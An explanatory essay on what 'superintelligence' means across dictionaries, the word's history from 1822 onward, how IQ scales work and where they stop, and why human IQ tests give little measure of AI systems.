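# What "superintelligence" means, and how it differs from very high human intelligence

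## What dictionaries mean by superintelligence

Superintelligence is intelligence above the human level, or a being that has it. People today mostly use the word about artificial intelligence, and companies such as Meta and Microsoft have made superintelligence a stated goal. In an older sense that is still in use, a person with an exceptional mind can also have "superintelligence". Dictionaries put all these senses under one headword, but their definitions differ in the details, so a machine may count as a superintelligence under one and not under another.

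Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity for learning, reasoning, understanding and similar mental activity, which is the first sense in Dictionary.com's entry *intelligence*. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' entry *artificial intelligence* defines AI as the study and development of computer systems that can copy intelligent human behaviour, though in everyday speech the term also covers the systems themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that exceeds people across nearly all of them. In June 2026, Dictionary.com's entry *ASI* still gave "airspeed indicator" and no AI sense, even though an example sentence under it was about AI.

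### The entries

Dictionary.com gives three senses of *superintelligence*: the cognitive capacity of an entity with "a higher level of intelligence than humans", the entity itself, and "an unusually high level of human intelligence". By these definitions, a speaker can correctly say that a machine has superintelligence, that the machine is a superintelligence, or that a girl who finished her degree at fourteen has superintelligence.

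Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* gives similar senses in a different order. It defines the entity first, then lists the capacity as a sub-sense, "the intelligence displayed by such an entity", with the example "the development of machine superintelligence". The order may be historical, since Merriam-Webster assigns the first known use, from about 1822, to the entity sense. The remaining sense is "an extremely or extraordinarily high degree of intelligence". Dictionary.com restricts this sense to human intelligence, whereas Merriam-Webster mentions people only in its examples, which concern someone who displays superintelligence in mathematics and some fictional teenagers with remarkable powers of empathy. Taken literally, Merriam-Webster's definition would also fit a computer of extraordinary ability that was still less intelligent than its programmers.

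Wiktionary sets the threshold at "surpassing the level of a human genius". A superintelligence by this definition must be more intelligent than the people whom the human sense describes.

The newest of these definitions comes from Cambridge Dictionary's blog post *New words* (3 March 2025), which defines "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a type of AI that is "much more intelligent than any human" and can think, act and learn independently and beyond people's abilities. The Dictionary.com and Merriam-Webster definitions don't require independence, so a system that could solve any problem it was given, but did nothing unprompted, might meet both of them but not Cambridge's. The same post defines "agentic AI" as AI that can decide and act without human input, so Cambridge's ASI is more or less agentic by definition.

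### Why one word covers a machine and a clever child

The ambiguity of "superintelligence" comes from both parts of the word. Even without the prefix, *intelligence* has several senses. Dictionary.com defines it as the capacity for reasoning, but also as the demonstration of a *high* mental capacity, as when someone writes with intelligence. It can also mean "an intelligent being or spirit", typically one without a body, such as an angel.

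The prefix *super* has two relevant meanings. Merriam-Webster distinguishes "more than", as in *superhuman*, from "in or to an extreme or excessive degree", as in *supersubtle*. Dictionary.com makes nearly the same distinction, between exceeding the limits of a class, as in *superhuman*, and having a property to a great degree, as in *supersensitive*. In the second sense, the thing described can stay within its class, as a supersensitive person is still a person.

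The word *superhuman* contains its own benchmark, "human", but *superintelligence* leaves the reader to decide what level of intelligence must be exceeded. Readers who choose the human level will apply the word to a machine or a god, while those who choose the normal level for a person can apply it to a clever child. The *Oxford English Dictionary* also has the second reading, in the words "greater than normal intelligence", which the linguist Brigitte Nerlich (2024) quotes in her blog post *Superintelligence*.

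The adjective *superintelligent* doesn't distinguish superintelligence from very high human intelligence. Merriam-Webster gives it a single sense, extremely or extraordinarily intelligent, and uses it in examples about a robot and a group of school underachievers.

### Countable and uncountable

*Superintelligence* is countable in the entity sense, as in *a superintelligence*, and uncountable in the capacity sense, like *strength* or *patience*. Merriam-Webster lists the plural *superintelligences*. When the word describes a human, it usually has the capacity sense, as in a line about a boy who might be "permanently cursed with superintelligence", which Dictionary.com quotes from a Chris Grabenstein novel. An article before the noun is therefore decent evidence that the writer means a being. Without an article, the reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether the ability belongs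 to a machine or a person.

The article "an" does not always show that "superintelligence" means a being. English allows "a" or "an" before an uncountable noun when an adjective comes with it (*a keen intelligence*, *a deep knowledge of Greek*). Merriam-Webster quotes the writer Terry Hong, who gives those fictional teenagers "an emotional superintelligence", meaning an ability they have. Dictionary.com quotes a March 2026 *Los Angeles Times* sentence about warnings that "an unfeeling superintelligence is upon us" and that we can't trust it. The phrase has the same structure, but here it plainly means a being, because a level of ability could not be "upon us".

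In newspapers, "superintelligence" without an article can often mean either a machine or a level of ability. Merriam-Webster collects examples from the autumn of 2025 in which prominent people call for a ban on superintelligence and technology companies spend billions to reach it. Such a ban could forbid building a certain kind of machine or raising any machine to a certain level of ability. These are usually the same, since an ability has to belong to something. They differ if many separate programs together supply the ability but none has it alone, a possibility AI researchers have argued about at length.

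When people talk of "reaching" superintelligence, they use the word for a moment in history rather than a being or an ability, a sense that none of the dictionaries lists. A CNN wire story from August 2025, also among Merriam-Webster's examples, explains superintelligence as "the theoretical point" at which AI becomes smarter than all humans at all knowledge work. A *Barron's* sentence from April 2026, which Dictionary.com quotes, gives almost the same explanation but applies the word to machines that do knowledge work better than any person.

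Cambridge Dictionary's entry for "artificial superintelligence" is slightly inconsistent. It marks the term as uncountable, just as Oxford marks "artificial intelligence", but its definition describes something that thinks, acts and learns, which are things a being does. Cambridge's example, from the technology site TechTarget, avoids this problem by adding a countable noun: "An ASI *system* has yet to exist".

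### Four questions the entries leave open

Applying these definitions to an actual system requires knowing whom it must surpass, in how many abilities, by how much, and whether it must be a machine. The dictionary definitions differ on these points or omit them. Two specialist reference pages are useful for comparison because their wording is more precise. One is on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and the other is *Superintelligent* on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety.

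| | Surpasses whom | In which abilities | By how much | Bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary.com | "humans" | intelligence, no further detail | any margin ("higher") | any entity |
| Merriam-Webster | "humans" | overall intelligence, or one measure of it | any margin ("surpasses") | any entity |
| Cambridge Dictionary | "any human" | thinking, acting, learning "etc." | "much more" | an AI |
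| EA Forum | any human | all relevant domains | "vastly" | machine or biological |
| Arbital | all humans | all cognitive domains | a significant margin, unless perfect performance rules one out | a machine, from the context |

Dictionary.com's phrase "a higher level of intelligence than humans" may only require a system to surpass the typical person. "Men are taller than women" is true in ordinary English, even though many women are taller than many men, because it compares typical cases. If the definition works the same way, a gifted physicist also qualifies, and the entity sense covers the human sense too. The editors are unlikely to intend that, since they list the human sense separately, but their wording allows it. Cambridge's "any human" rules it out by requiring a system to surpass even the cleverest person alive. Wiktionary also rules it out by using a genius as the point of comparison.

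The CNN story's "all humans" is ambiguous in a different way, since it could mean each human individually or humanity working together. These standards are far apart, because a machine might outdo every living mathematician individually and still produce less than the whole profession does in a year. The comparison class, meaning the people a system must surpass, can therefore range from the average person to the whole species. The dictionaries disagree only about the lower end of that range.

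Merriam-Webster's definition is by far the most permissive about how many abilities a superintelligence needs. An entity qualifies if it surpasses humans in overall intelligence "or in some particular measure of intelligence". People have long treated skill at chess as such a measure. If it is one, a program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is a superintelligence by this definition. Most writers on AI would call that program *superhuman* at chess, meaning better than every human at one stated task, and would reserve *superintelligence* for something broader.

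Merriam-Webster's definition includes systems that do only one thing, such as chess programs, but it is unclear whether its editors had such narrow programs in mind. Their example for the sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "A speed superintelligence could do everything a human mind could do, but much faster." Such a system would be as broad as a human mind and surpass it in speed. Both specialist pages exclude narrow systems because they require superiority in every area. The newspapers fall somewhere in between with "knowledge work", which includes law and programming but not plumbing.

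Unlike the others, Arbital's definition accounts for tasks in which a wide lead, or any lead, is impossible. Two careful players of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) will draw every game, however intelligent one of them is, so no being could meet a definition that required victory in every domain. Arbital therefore accepts "optimal" performance, meaning performance that cannot be improved on, in place of a lead.

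Dictionaries differ on how far a superintelligence must exceed human intelligence. Dictionary.com uses only "higher", so a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive would qualify. Definitions with "much more" or "vastly" require a larger lead, but they leave no name for something that is more intelligent than everyone, yet not by enough to be a superintelligence.

Arbital distinguishes two levels of superhuman ability within a single domain. A *weakly superhuman* machine is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time, such as a chess program that usually beats the world champion but sometimes loses. A *strongly superhuman* machine is better than all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. These definitions are more orderly than any in the dictionaries,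 but neither "significant" nor "vastly" has a number attached. AI researchers and companies have tried to supply numbers, mostly since 2023.

The word "entity" does not limit superintelligence to machines. The EA Forum page explicitly says that a superintelligence could be a machine or a biological being, the latter produced through genetic engineering or other modification of people. The biological case is awkward for the dictionary definitions. Suppose geneticists produced a woman who could far outthink everyone else who had ever lived. She would be an entity above the level of other humans, and also a human with an unusually high level of intelligence. Whether she fits one of Dictionary.com's senses or all three depends on whether she still counts as human, which is not a question about intelligence.

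"Superintelligence" doesn't have to mean a machine unless "artificial" comes before it, though newspapers now tend to drop the adjective and still mean a machine. In the earliest recorded use, an 1822 quotation that Nerlich found in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the word was applied to God.

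## The word before computers: a divine being, then a clever person

The earliest known use of "superintelligence" is in a definition of providence, the theological term for God's management of the world. In 1822 a writer explained that "providence" means an act of providing and "is applied to the Divine Superintelligence". Nerlich quotes the line from the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), which defines this sense of "superintelligence" as "a super-intelligent being, esp. a spiritual one, or one alien to humankind", and specifically as God, or a god, as the author of intelligent design.

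The idea predates the noun. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Providence* (1778 edition) defines providence as the direction of the universe by "a superior intelligent Being" who occasionally alters or suspends the laws of nature. "Superintelligence" is almost a contraction of that phrase. It also differs by only a few letters from "superintendence", and by 1835 the naturalist F. W. Hope was writing of a "Superintending Power". The 1822 writer may have had both words in mind, or even written one for the other, though that is a guess.

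The 1822 example is the earliest the OED's editors have found, but its writer may not have invented the word, and an earlier use could still be found. The editors have been revising the whole dictionary since 2000, re-examining the evidence for every entry and adding earlier examples where they can (Williams, 2023, *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*). They must have worked on "superintelligence" fairly recently, because the entry includes a quotation from 2007.

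Merriam-Webster dates the word to about 1822, presumably for the same use of it to mean God rather than anything like the very fast mind in the dictionary's modern example.

From 1839 the word could also mean a capacity that a living person might have. The OED, as Nerlich quotes it, defines this as the capacity to apprehend what lies "beyond the normal range of human intelligence or understanding", in other words spiritual or paranormal insight. It depended on what the person perceived, regardless of how well they reasoned. A medium who really heard from the dead would have had superintelligence in this sense even if she couldn't do simple arithmetic.

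Victorian spiritualists discussed superior beings and gifted people together. In *On Miracles and Modern Spiritualism*, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace discussed people "gifted with unusual powers of perception" before presenting the evidence for "preter-human intelligences", meaning intelligences beyond the human. Another spiritualist book, *Studies in the Out-Lying Fields of Psychic Science*, says that some people are acutely sensitive to impressions from other minds without knowing it, and that we call this sensitivity "genius". Neither passage uses the word "superintelligence", so they can't show how its meaning changed.

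The OED dates the human sense, "great intellectual power or ability", to about 1876. Nerlich treats this as the modern meaning and describes the word's history as a shift from the divine to the spiritual and then to the digital. The dates fit that account, but they also fit the possibility that English speakers coined the word more than once from "super-" and "intelligence", with a different meaning each time.

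### The two meanings of "super-"

*Super* is Latin for "above". Dictionaries now give the prefix two meanings, "beyond the kind" (*supernatural*) and "to a high degree" (*supersensitive*), and both were old by 1822. In 1594 the pamphleteer Thomas Nashe called the scholar Erasmus "superingenious", meaning extremely clever. Religious writers used "superangelical" for something beyond the nature of an angel.

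Whether any superintelligence exists depends on the reading. On the "high degree" reading the answer is trivially yes, because people differ in ability and some will always be well above normal. On the "beyond the kind" reading there may be none, since even a much cleverer human is still human. A religious reader in 1822 would have said that there was one, and an atheist would have disagreed.

The meaning of "beyond the kind" depends on which kind one means. In 1789 Thomas Taylor, who translated the Greek Neoplatonists, wrote that every god is "super-intellectual". In that philosophy the gods stand above intellect altogether, just as they stand above life and being, so Taylor did not mean that they are better at thinking. "Superintelligence" could likewise have meant something above intelligence altogether. But the OED's "super-intelligent being" is still intelligent, and it exceeds the human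 kind of intelligence.

"Super-" can also mean "too much", as in *supercritical* for someone who finds fault with everything. The Scottish essayist John Brown complained in an 1871 letter about "too many big words and hints of superknowledge". Writers could therefore already use the prefix to sneer at clever people about five years before the OED's first evidence for the human sense of "superintelligence".

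"Superintelligence" meant a divine being before it meant a clever person, but the word *supervillain* developed in the opposite direction. According to a dictionary entry that Boing Boing's *What is a supervillain* (2022) reproduces, the OED has evidence from 1912 for the meaning "an extremely villainous person". The narrower meaning, a comic-book character with superhuman powers or magical science, came later. Since the order can go either way, the human sense of "superintelligence" need not have grown out of the religious one. A writer in the 1870s who had never heard of the Divine Superintelligence could have put "super-" in front of "intelligence" and expected readers to understand.

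### Why the word came to describe people

The prefix made the human sense possible, but it doesn't explain why that sense appeared in the 1870s, when "superingenious" was already centuries old. *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* offers some history that may help explain the timing. Chiang, a science fiction writer, asks how anyone came to imagine a superhuman mind. For centuries, he writes, European thinkers arranged all things in a Great Chain of Being, with plants at the bottom, then animals, humans, angels and God. Nothing moved up or down the chain, so anything above a human had to be an angel or God.

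Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He emphasised that evolution branches without a goal, but most of his readers pictured a line that could continue past humans. Chiang thinks people could not imagine something "more than human without being supernatural" until then. Meanwhile, Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton proposed that mental abilities could be measured. Galton published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and spent part of the 1880s and 1890s timing people's reactions to gauge their mental ability. The first questionnaires for measuring children's intelligence, the forerunners of IQ tests, followed in 1905.

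The OED's date of about 1876 falls in the middle of all this, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Chiang is explaining a theme in fiction and doesn't discuss the OED's dates. People also knew long before Galton that some people were cleverer than others. Galton added the idea of intelligence as a quantity, with a normal amount that a person could exceed, and that idea makes the human sense of the word easier to define.

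Novelists soon combined the two meanings in one character. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which Chiang says is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence, is about Victor Stott, the son of a famous cricketer. His father wants a son free of all habits whom he can train to be an exceptional player, but Victor has an enormous head and an intellect that terrifies educated men. Beresford presents him as more than human, although he is human by birth and could count as an extremely clever boy.

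HILOBROW's *Semiopunk (3)* (2023) lists the "sf novels of super-intelligence" that came after Beresford's, including Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, which began as a story in 1959. Stapledon's hero is another child prodigy, who announces at five that he has finished with mathematics. Keyes's hero gains his intelligence through an operation. The typical superintelligence in this tradition is a person, and according to Chiang, machines largely took over the role only after 1993.

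These writers all had trouble showing what such a mind would do. When Vernor Vinge, later known for his essay on machine superintelligence, submitted a story about a superintelligent character in the 1960s, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Beresford avoided the problem by killing Victor off early. Writers can portray characters who are merely very clever, so Campbell's objection makes sense only if "superintelligent" means beyond the human kind.

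Chiang also points out that "prodigy" once meant anything monstrous and now usually means a precocious child. "Superintelligence" changed in a similar way: it first referred to something uncanny, and people later used it for bright children.

### Mockery, nerds and a cursed schoolboy

The OED quotes a writer who declared in 1916 that the Germans were "no Imperial race", for all their belief in themselves, "their super-intelligence and their Kultur". The writer is being ironic about the Germans' high opinion of their own minds, and leaving *Kultur* in German adds to the sneer.

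British readers in 1916 would have understood the joke easily for two reasons. One was a fashion for "super-" that followed "superman", the English version of Friedrich Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. Within a few years newspapers were writing about a super-critic and a super-dramatist, the poet W. H. Davies had published *The Autobiography of a Super-Tramp*, and the US fleet was to get "super-Dreadnoughts". The other reason was the war with Germany. That April, a reviewer in The Spectator (1916) wrote that a new book by a Mr Robertson "wholly demolishes" the German claim to superiority by race. "Super-intelligence" therefore suggested a nation that thought itself a higher type of human being, and the writer of the joke was denying that the Germans had even the ordinary talent for running an empire.

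The latest OED quotation that Nerlich gives, from 2007, has a friendlier tone. It comes from a news database and describes "movie nerds", science or computer whizzes whose superintelligence "makes up for social and physical limitations". Such characters are common in films. The word is used without irony, though not quite as a compliment, and it means the same as "great intelligence".

Merriam-Webster quotes a line in which Terry Hong attributes "emotional superintelligence" to some fictional teenagers. The phrase plays on "emotional intelligence", the popular term for skill with feelings, and Hong uses it to describe an impressive gift. Merriam-Webster's editors treat it as an extreme degree of an ordinary ability, but the novel is about teenagers with special powers, so it could just as well be an ability that no real person has.

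Dictionary.com illustrates the word with a comic example from Chris Grabenstein's children's novel *The Smartest Kid in the Universe*, whose hero has eaten a jar of jelly beans that contain knowledge. The boy is "permanently cursed with superintelligence", and his next thought is that he should probably do something with it. In Kelly Thompson's novel *The Girl Who Would Be King*, which (Roughly) Daily quotes, the speaker is strong, but her powers "in no way include super-intelligence". She treats it as a superpower that a comic-book character either has or lacks.

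None of these quotations is plain praise of a real person. The closest is an unattributed phrase in Merriam-Webster, "displayed superintelligence in mathematics". A few dictionary examples can't show how often people use the word in each way, but the pattern isn't surprising. Someone who admires a mathematician can say "brilliant" or "a genius", and "superintelligence" sounds like a joke or a comic book by comparison.

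### Did John von Neumann coin the word?

On 30 September 2026 the Indian magazine Business Today wrote that the mathematician John von Neumann first used the term "superintelligence" in the early 1950s, to describe the possibility that machines would surpass human intellectual abilities. The article gives no source for this.

As a claim about the word, it is wrong by about 130 years. Before von Neumann was born in 1903, "superintelligence" had already meant God, paranormal insight and great intellectual power. Even the wartime jibe at the Germans appeared when he was a schoolboy in Budapest. If the OED found an example older than the one from 1822, the error would only be larger.

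A narrower claim, that von Neumann was the first to use the word for machines, would be harder to dismiss, because the 1822 quotation is about God. But it would need the support of a passage in which von Neumann uses the word, or at least a report from someone who heard him use it, and Business Today provides neither.

The mistake may come from confusion with the word "singularity". In a tribute published in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technological progress, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam's sentence is about the speed of technological change and doesn't mention intelligence. Vinge later made "the singularity" famous as the name for the time when machines become more intelligent than people, so a writer summarising that history could easily have credited von Neumann with the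 wrong term.

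## Exceptional human intelligence as a score, and where the score stops

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wrote the questionnaires of 1905 to find children in Paris schools who needed special teaching. They set each child short tasks, such as repeating a string of digits or explaining a word, and in 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the tasks for eight-year-olds but not those for nine-year-olds had a *mental age* of eight, whatever the child's real age. Binet thought the scale put children in order but did not measure intelligence the way one measures a length.

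### Ratio IQ and the label "genius"

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the result by 100 in his American version of Binet's test, the Stanford-Binet of 1916, and so arrived at the *ratio IQ*:

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ real age

An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125. Terman also named the score ranges, calling those above 140 "near" genius or genius.

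At that point, Terman had little evidence that such children became geniuses. In 1921 he began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had scored 140 or more. As adults they did well in the professions, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the prize in physics, took Terman's test as boys and scored too low to get into the study.

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, looked for children far above Terman's line. *Children Above 180 IQ* describes the twelve she found in and around the city in more than twenty years. Her husband completed the book and published it in 1942, three years after her death. Many of the children were lonely because few others their age could play the elaborate games they wanted to play. Hollingworth concluded that an IQ of about 125 to 155 was best for a happy childhood, because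 a child in that range is clever enough to lead other children and they can still follow.

A five-year-old with a ratio IQ of 200 performs like a typical ten-year-old. In 1917, Terman estimated Galton's childhood IQ at close to 200 from family letters, including one in which Galton, aged four, said he could read any English book. Such a score is impressive, but it measures how early a child reached a level of ability that is ordinary among older children.

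The ratio also doesn't work for adults, because mental age stops rising. A man of forty with a ratio IQ of 200 would have to perform like a typical man of eighty. Terman avoided this by treating everyone over sixteen as sixteen. The ratio could then still be calculated, but an adult's score was hard to interpret.

Even among children, the same ratio could be rarer at one age than at another. In the 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) was about 12.5 points at age six and 20 at age twelve. A six-year-old with an IQ of 125 was therefore as unusual as a twelve-year-old with 140.

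### What a score of 200 would mean today

David Wechsler, the chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, dropped mental age from the adult test that he published in 1939. He compared people with others of their own age, and most modern tests do the same. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, works out where each raw score falls in the ranking for that age group, and finds the matching point on a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape. The *deviation IQ* is then

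IQ = 100 + 15z

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone exactly in the middle has z = 0 and an IQ of 100, and someone two standard deviations above it has 130.

An IQ score is based on a person's rank in the population, so anyone can convert it back into a rank. An IQ of 160 is (160 − 100) ÷ 15 = 4 standard deviations above the mean. The share of a normal curve above that point is 0.00003167, or about 1 in 31,600. The last column below applies the same calculation to a world population of about 8.3 billion.

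| Deviation IQ | z | People who score at least this | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

If psychologists could rank everyone alive, the person at the top would have an IQ of about 195. Only one person in 76 billion would score 200, and that is about nine times the number of people alive today. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so perhaps one or two of them would have reached that score.

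Hollingworth's twelve children show how much ratio IQ and deviation IQ can differ. On the deviation scale, a score of 180 occurs in about 1 in 21 million people. At that rate, the United States of 1930, with about 123 million people, would have had about six such people of any age. One psychologist is unlikely to have found twelve such children around a single city. The children were very unusual, but their ratio scores made them seem rarer than they were.

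The most famous very high IQ has the same explanation. The *Guinness Book of Records* used to list the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant at 228. That figure comes from a childhood test that gave her a mental age of 22 years and 10 months at the age of ten. Guinness dropped the category in 1990. Even two deviation IQs may not be comparable, since some tests use a standard deviation other than 15. On a Cattell test, which uses 24, about 1 person in 65,000 would score 200 or higher, which is well over 100,000 people worldwide.

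### Where real tests stop

Ordinary IQ tests stop far below 195. The main scores on the current Wechsler tests and the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet stop at 160, and the free online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society, stops at 145. Scores have an upper limit because a test has only so many hard questions. Two children who answer everything correctly get the same score, even if one found the test easy and the other only just managed.

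A deeper problem is that the samples are small. For the fifth edition of Wechsler's test for children, the publisher tested 2,200 children, 200 in each year of age. The best of 200 children stands at about 139 on the deviation scale, so a score of 155 relies on the assumed shape of the curve, not on results from children that rare. Publishers offer extended scales for very gifted children, which run past 200. Those scores can help tell such children apart, but they can't establish the rank that the formula implies, because nobody has compared a child with 76 billion others.

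Writing harder questions and testing more people would not help much, because an IQ score is a rank. A rank shows who is ahead of whom but not by how much, just as the finishing order of a race leaves out the times. The scale doesn't even record changes in the whole population. The political scientist James Flynn documented that people got better at IQ tests by around three points a decade during the twentieth century, and test publishers responded by resetting the average to 100.

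Suppose a machine took a perfect IQ test and beat everyone alive. It would rank first among eight billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. It would get the same score whether it was slightly better than the best person or far better. IQ therefore can't measure the difference between a genius and a superintelligence, however good the test is.

### The most able children

A harder test can still show differences among people who reach the top of ordinary tests. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. He gave twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test that Americans usually take at about seventeen. Children who had all scored in the top few per cent on tests for their age had SAT scores spread across most of the scale, which runs from 200 to 800 for each part.

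The study has since followed more than 5,000 people in five groups, most of them identified through such early testing. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, who now run it at Vanderbilt University, reported with Harrison Kell in 2014 on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning at thirteen. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, and the group had produced 85 books, 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles.

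A smaller group is 320 people who, before turning thirteen, scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal part. The researchers put that at about 1 in 10,000, which would correspond to a deviation IQ of 156. By age 38, about 44 per cent of them held a doctorate, compared with roughly 2 per cent of Americans. Within the top 1 per cent, those who had scored highest as children later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just qualified. So ability doesn't stop mattering above some threshold, though psychologists have sometimes supposed it does.

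The children in the study had families or teachers who entered them for a talent search, and a high score may have brought them opportunities afterwards. The study shows that early scores predict achievement, but it can't show how much of that achievement comes from the ability itself.

A child could enter the group of 320 on mathematical or verbal ability alone, and many were much stronger in one than in the other. In 2007 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow studied 2,409 participants, separating the *level* of ability, the sum of the two SAT scores, from its *tilt*, the mathematics score minus the verbal score. Level predicted whether participants would achieve something creative, and tilt predicted what kind of achievement it would be. Those who leaned towards mathematics tended to get patents and science posts, while the others were more likely to write novels or teach the humanities.

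A single IQ score averages this tilt away. Two of these children could have the same total but be good at quite different things, and neither has to be the best in the group at anything. Arbital's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in every cognitive domain, so a superintelligence in this sense would need abilities that are more even than these children's, as well as stronger.

### An IQ of 6,455

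In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom makes fun of the idea of giving a future AI an IQ score. He points out that even if we somehow knew the AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. It might only have special-purpose programs for answering typical intelligence-test questions.

Bostrom intends the number to be absurd, and it is. On the deviation scale it is about 424 standard deviations above the average, a rarity of one in a number with nearly 39,000 digits. No population could be large enough for the score to mean anything. His other point, about special-purpose programs, doesn't depend on the size of the number and would apply just as well to an AI with an IQ of 130.

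A modest program of that kind already existed when he wrote. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a 2003 program that an undergraduate wrote in about a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It recognised a few common types of question, such as "which number comes next?", and checked the sequence against a handful of patterns. Given 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it could work out that each number is twice the one before, minus one. For other types of question, the researchers gave it the average score for random guessing. It still scored above 100 on some tests, which by that measure made it more intelligent than the average person.

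### The case against human IQ tests for machines

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were replying to Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to give their computers IQ tests. He wanted to start with IBM's program Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and proposed that experts compile a battery of tests for it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that this would be more informative than a quiz show or a game of chess. They also expected the experts to find tests that the small program would fail.

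But they thought this would change the test's purpose. The experts would be choosing questions because machines did badly on them, which is how websites choose the distorted letters that visitors must type to prove they are human. These puzzles separate people from current software, and designers have to replace them whenever the software improves. Reading distorted letters takes no great intelligence, so a battery that grew this way would gradually come to test whether the test-taker is human rather than how intelligent it is.

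Their more fundamental objection is that an IQ compares a person with other people of the same age, and machines have no equivalent group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous", since a programmer can build one that behaves in any way a computer can. One could even write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones, and its score would be meaningless because IQ scoring assumes the opposite pattern.

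A machine that solves as many puzzles as the top 1 per cent of people can be ranked with them on those puzzles, even without a population of machines to compare it with. But an IQ is also supposed to indicate ability beyond the puzzles. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as the *g factor*, for general intelligence. This is why half an hour of number sequences can help predict how a stranger will cope with a law degree. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the correlations come from human data and may not hold for machines. Completing sequences is closely tied to *g* in people, yet the student's program did it well and could do almost nothing else.

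IQ tests also leave out whatever nearly all people can do, because a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't help to rank anyone. A test for adults doesn't need to check whether the person can recognise a face or remember the start of the conversation, but an examiner can't assume that a machine can do these things. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests whose difficulty is defined mathematically rather than by how people perform, though the student's program had also scored slightly better than people on an early attempt at such a test.

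*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It compares an AI's IQ to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died.

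They also give a condition that a test must meet before anyone can compare two groups with it. In their model, a score on question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, such as intelligence, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, αᵢ is a fixed starting level, and εᵢ is noise. *Measurement invariance* holds if people with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. If a question tests reasoning in people but memory in a language model, λᵢ differs between them, and equal scores no longer imply equal reasoning.

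Researchers can check this with data. Sühr and colleagues give a worked example, but it is about personality tests and doesn't show that intelligence tests fail in the same way. They accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal something about what the models can do, though they reject inferring a human trait from the score.

### How an AI gets its IQ

Psychologists were giving these tests to chatbots by 2023. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT a standard test for adults, on which it reached the maximum score on some parts. The commentary page *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* lists the result as a verbal IQ of 155. One part asks for the meanings of words such as "gadget", a question poorly suited to a program trained on a vast amount of online text.

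Most of the AI IQ scores in the news since then come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) describes how Lott began with the Mensa Norway test, which has 35 picture puzzles. Because chatbots at the time often misread the pictures, he described each puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, equivalent to an IQ of 85 on that test.

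Mensa Norway's test gives no score below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards at three points a question. A program that guesses at random would score 63.5 on this extended scale, so a low score doesn't show that a program has the mind of a person with that IQ.

The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Lott responded by writing a second set that he keeps off the internet. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported 136 on the public puzzles and 116 on the unpublished ones. About 1 person in 120 scores at least 136, and about 1 in 7 scores at least 116. Both of o3's scores were averages of seven attempts, and TrackingAI gave no margin of error for either. Familiarity with the public questions could explain the gap, but so could a difference between the two sets of puzzles.

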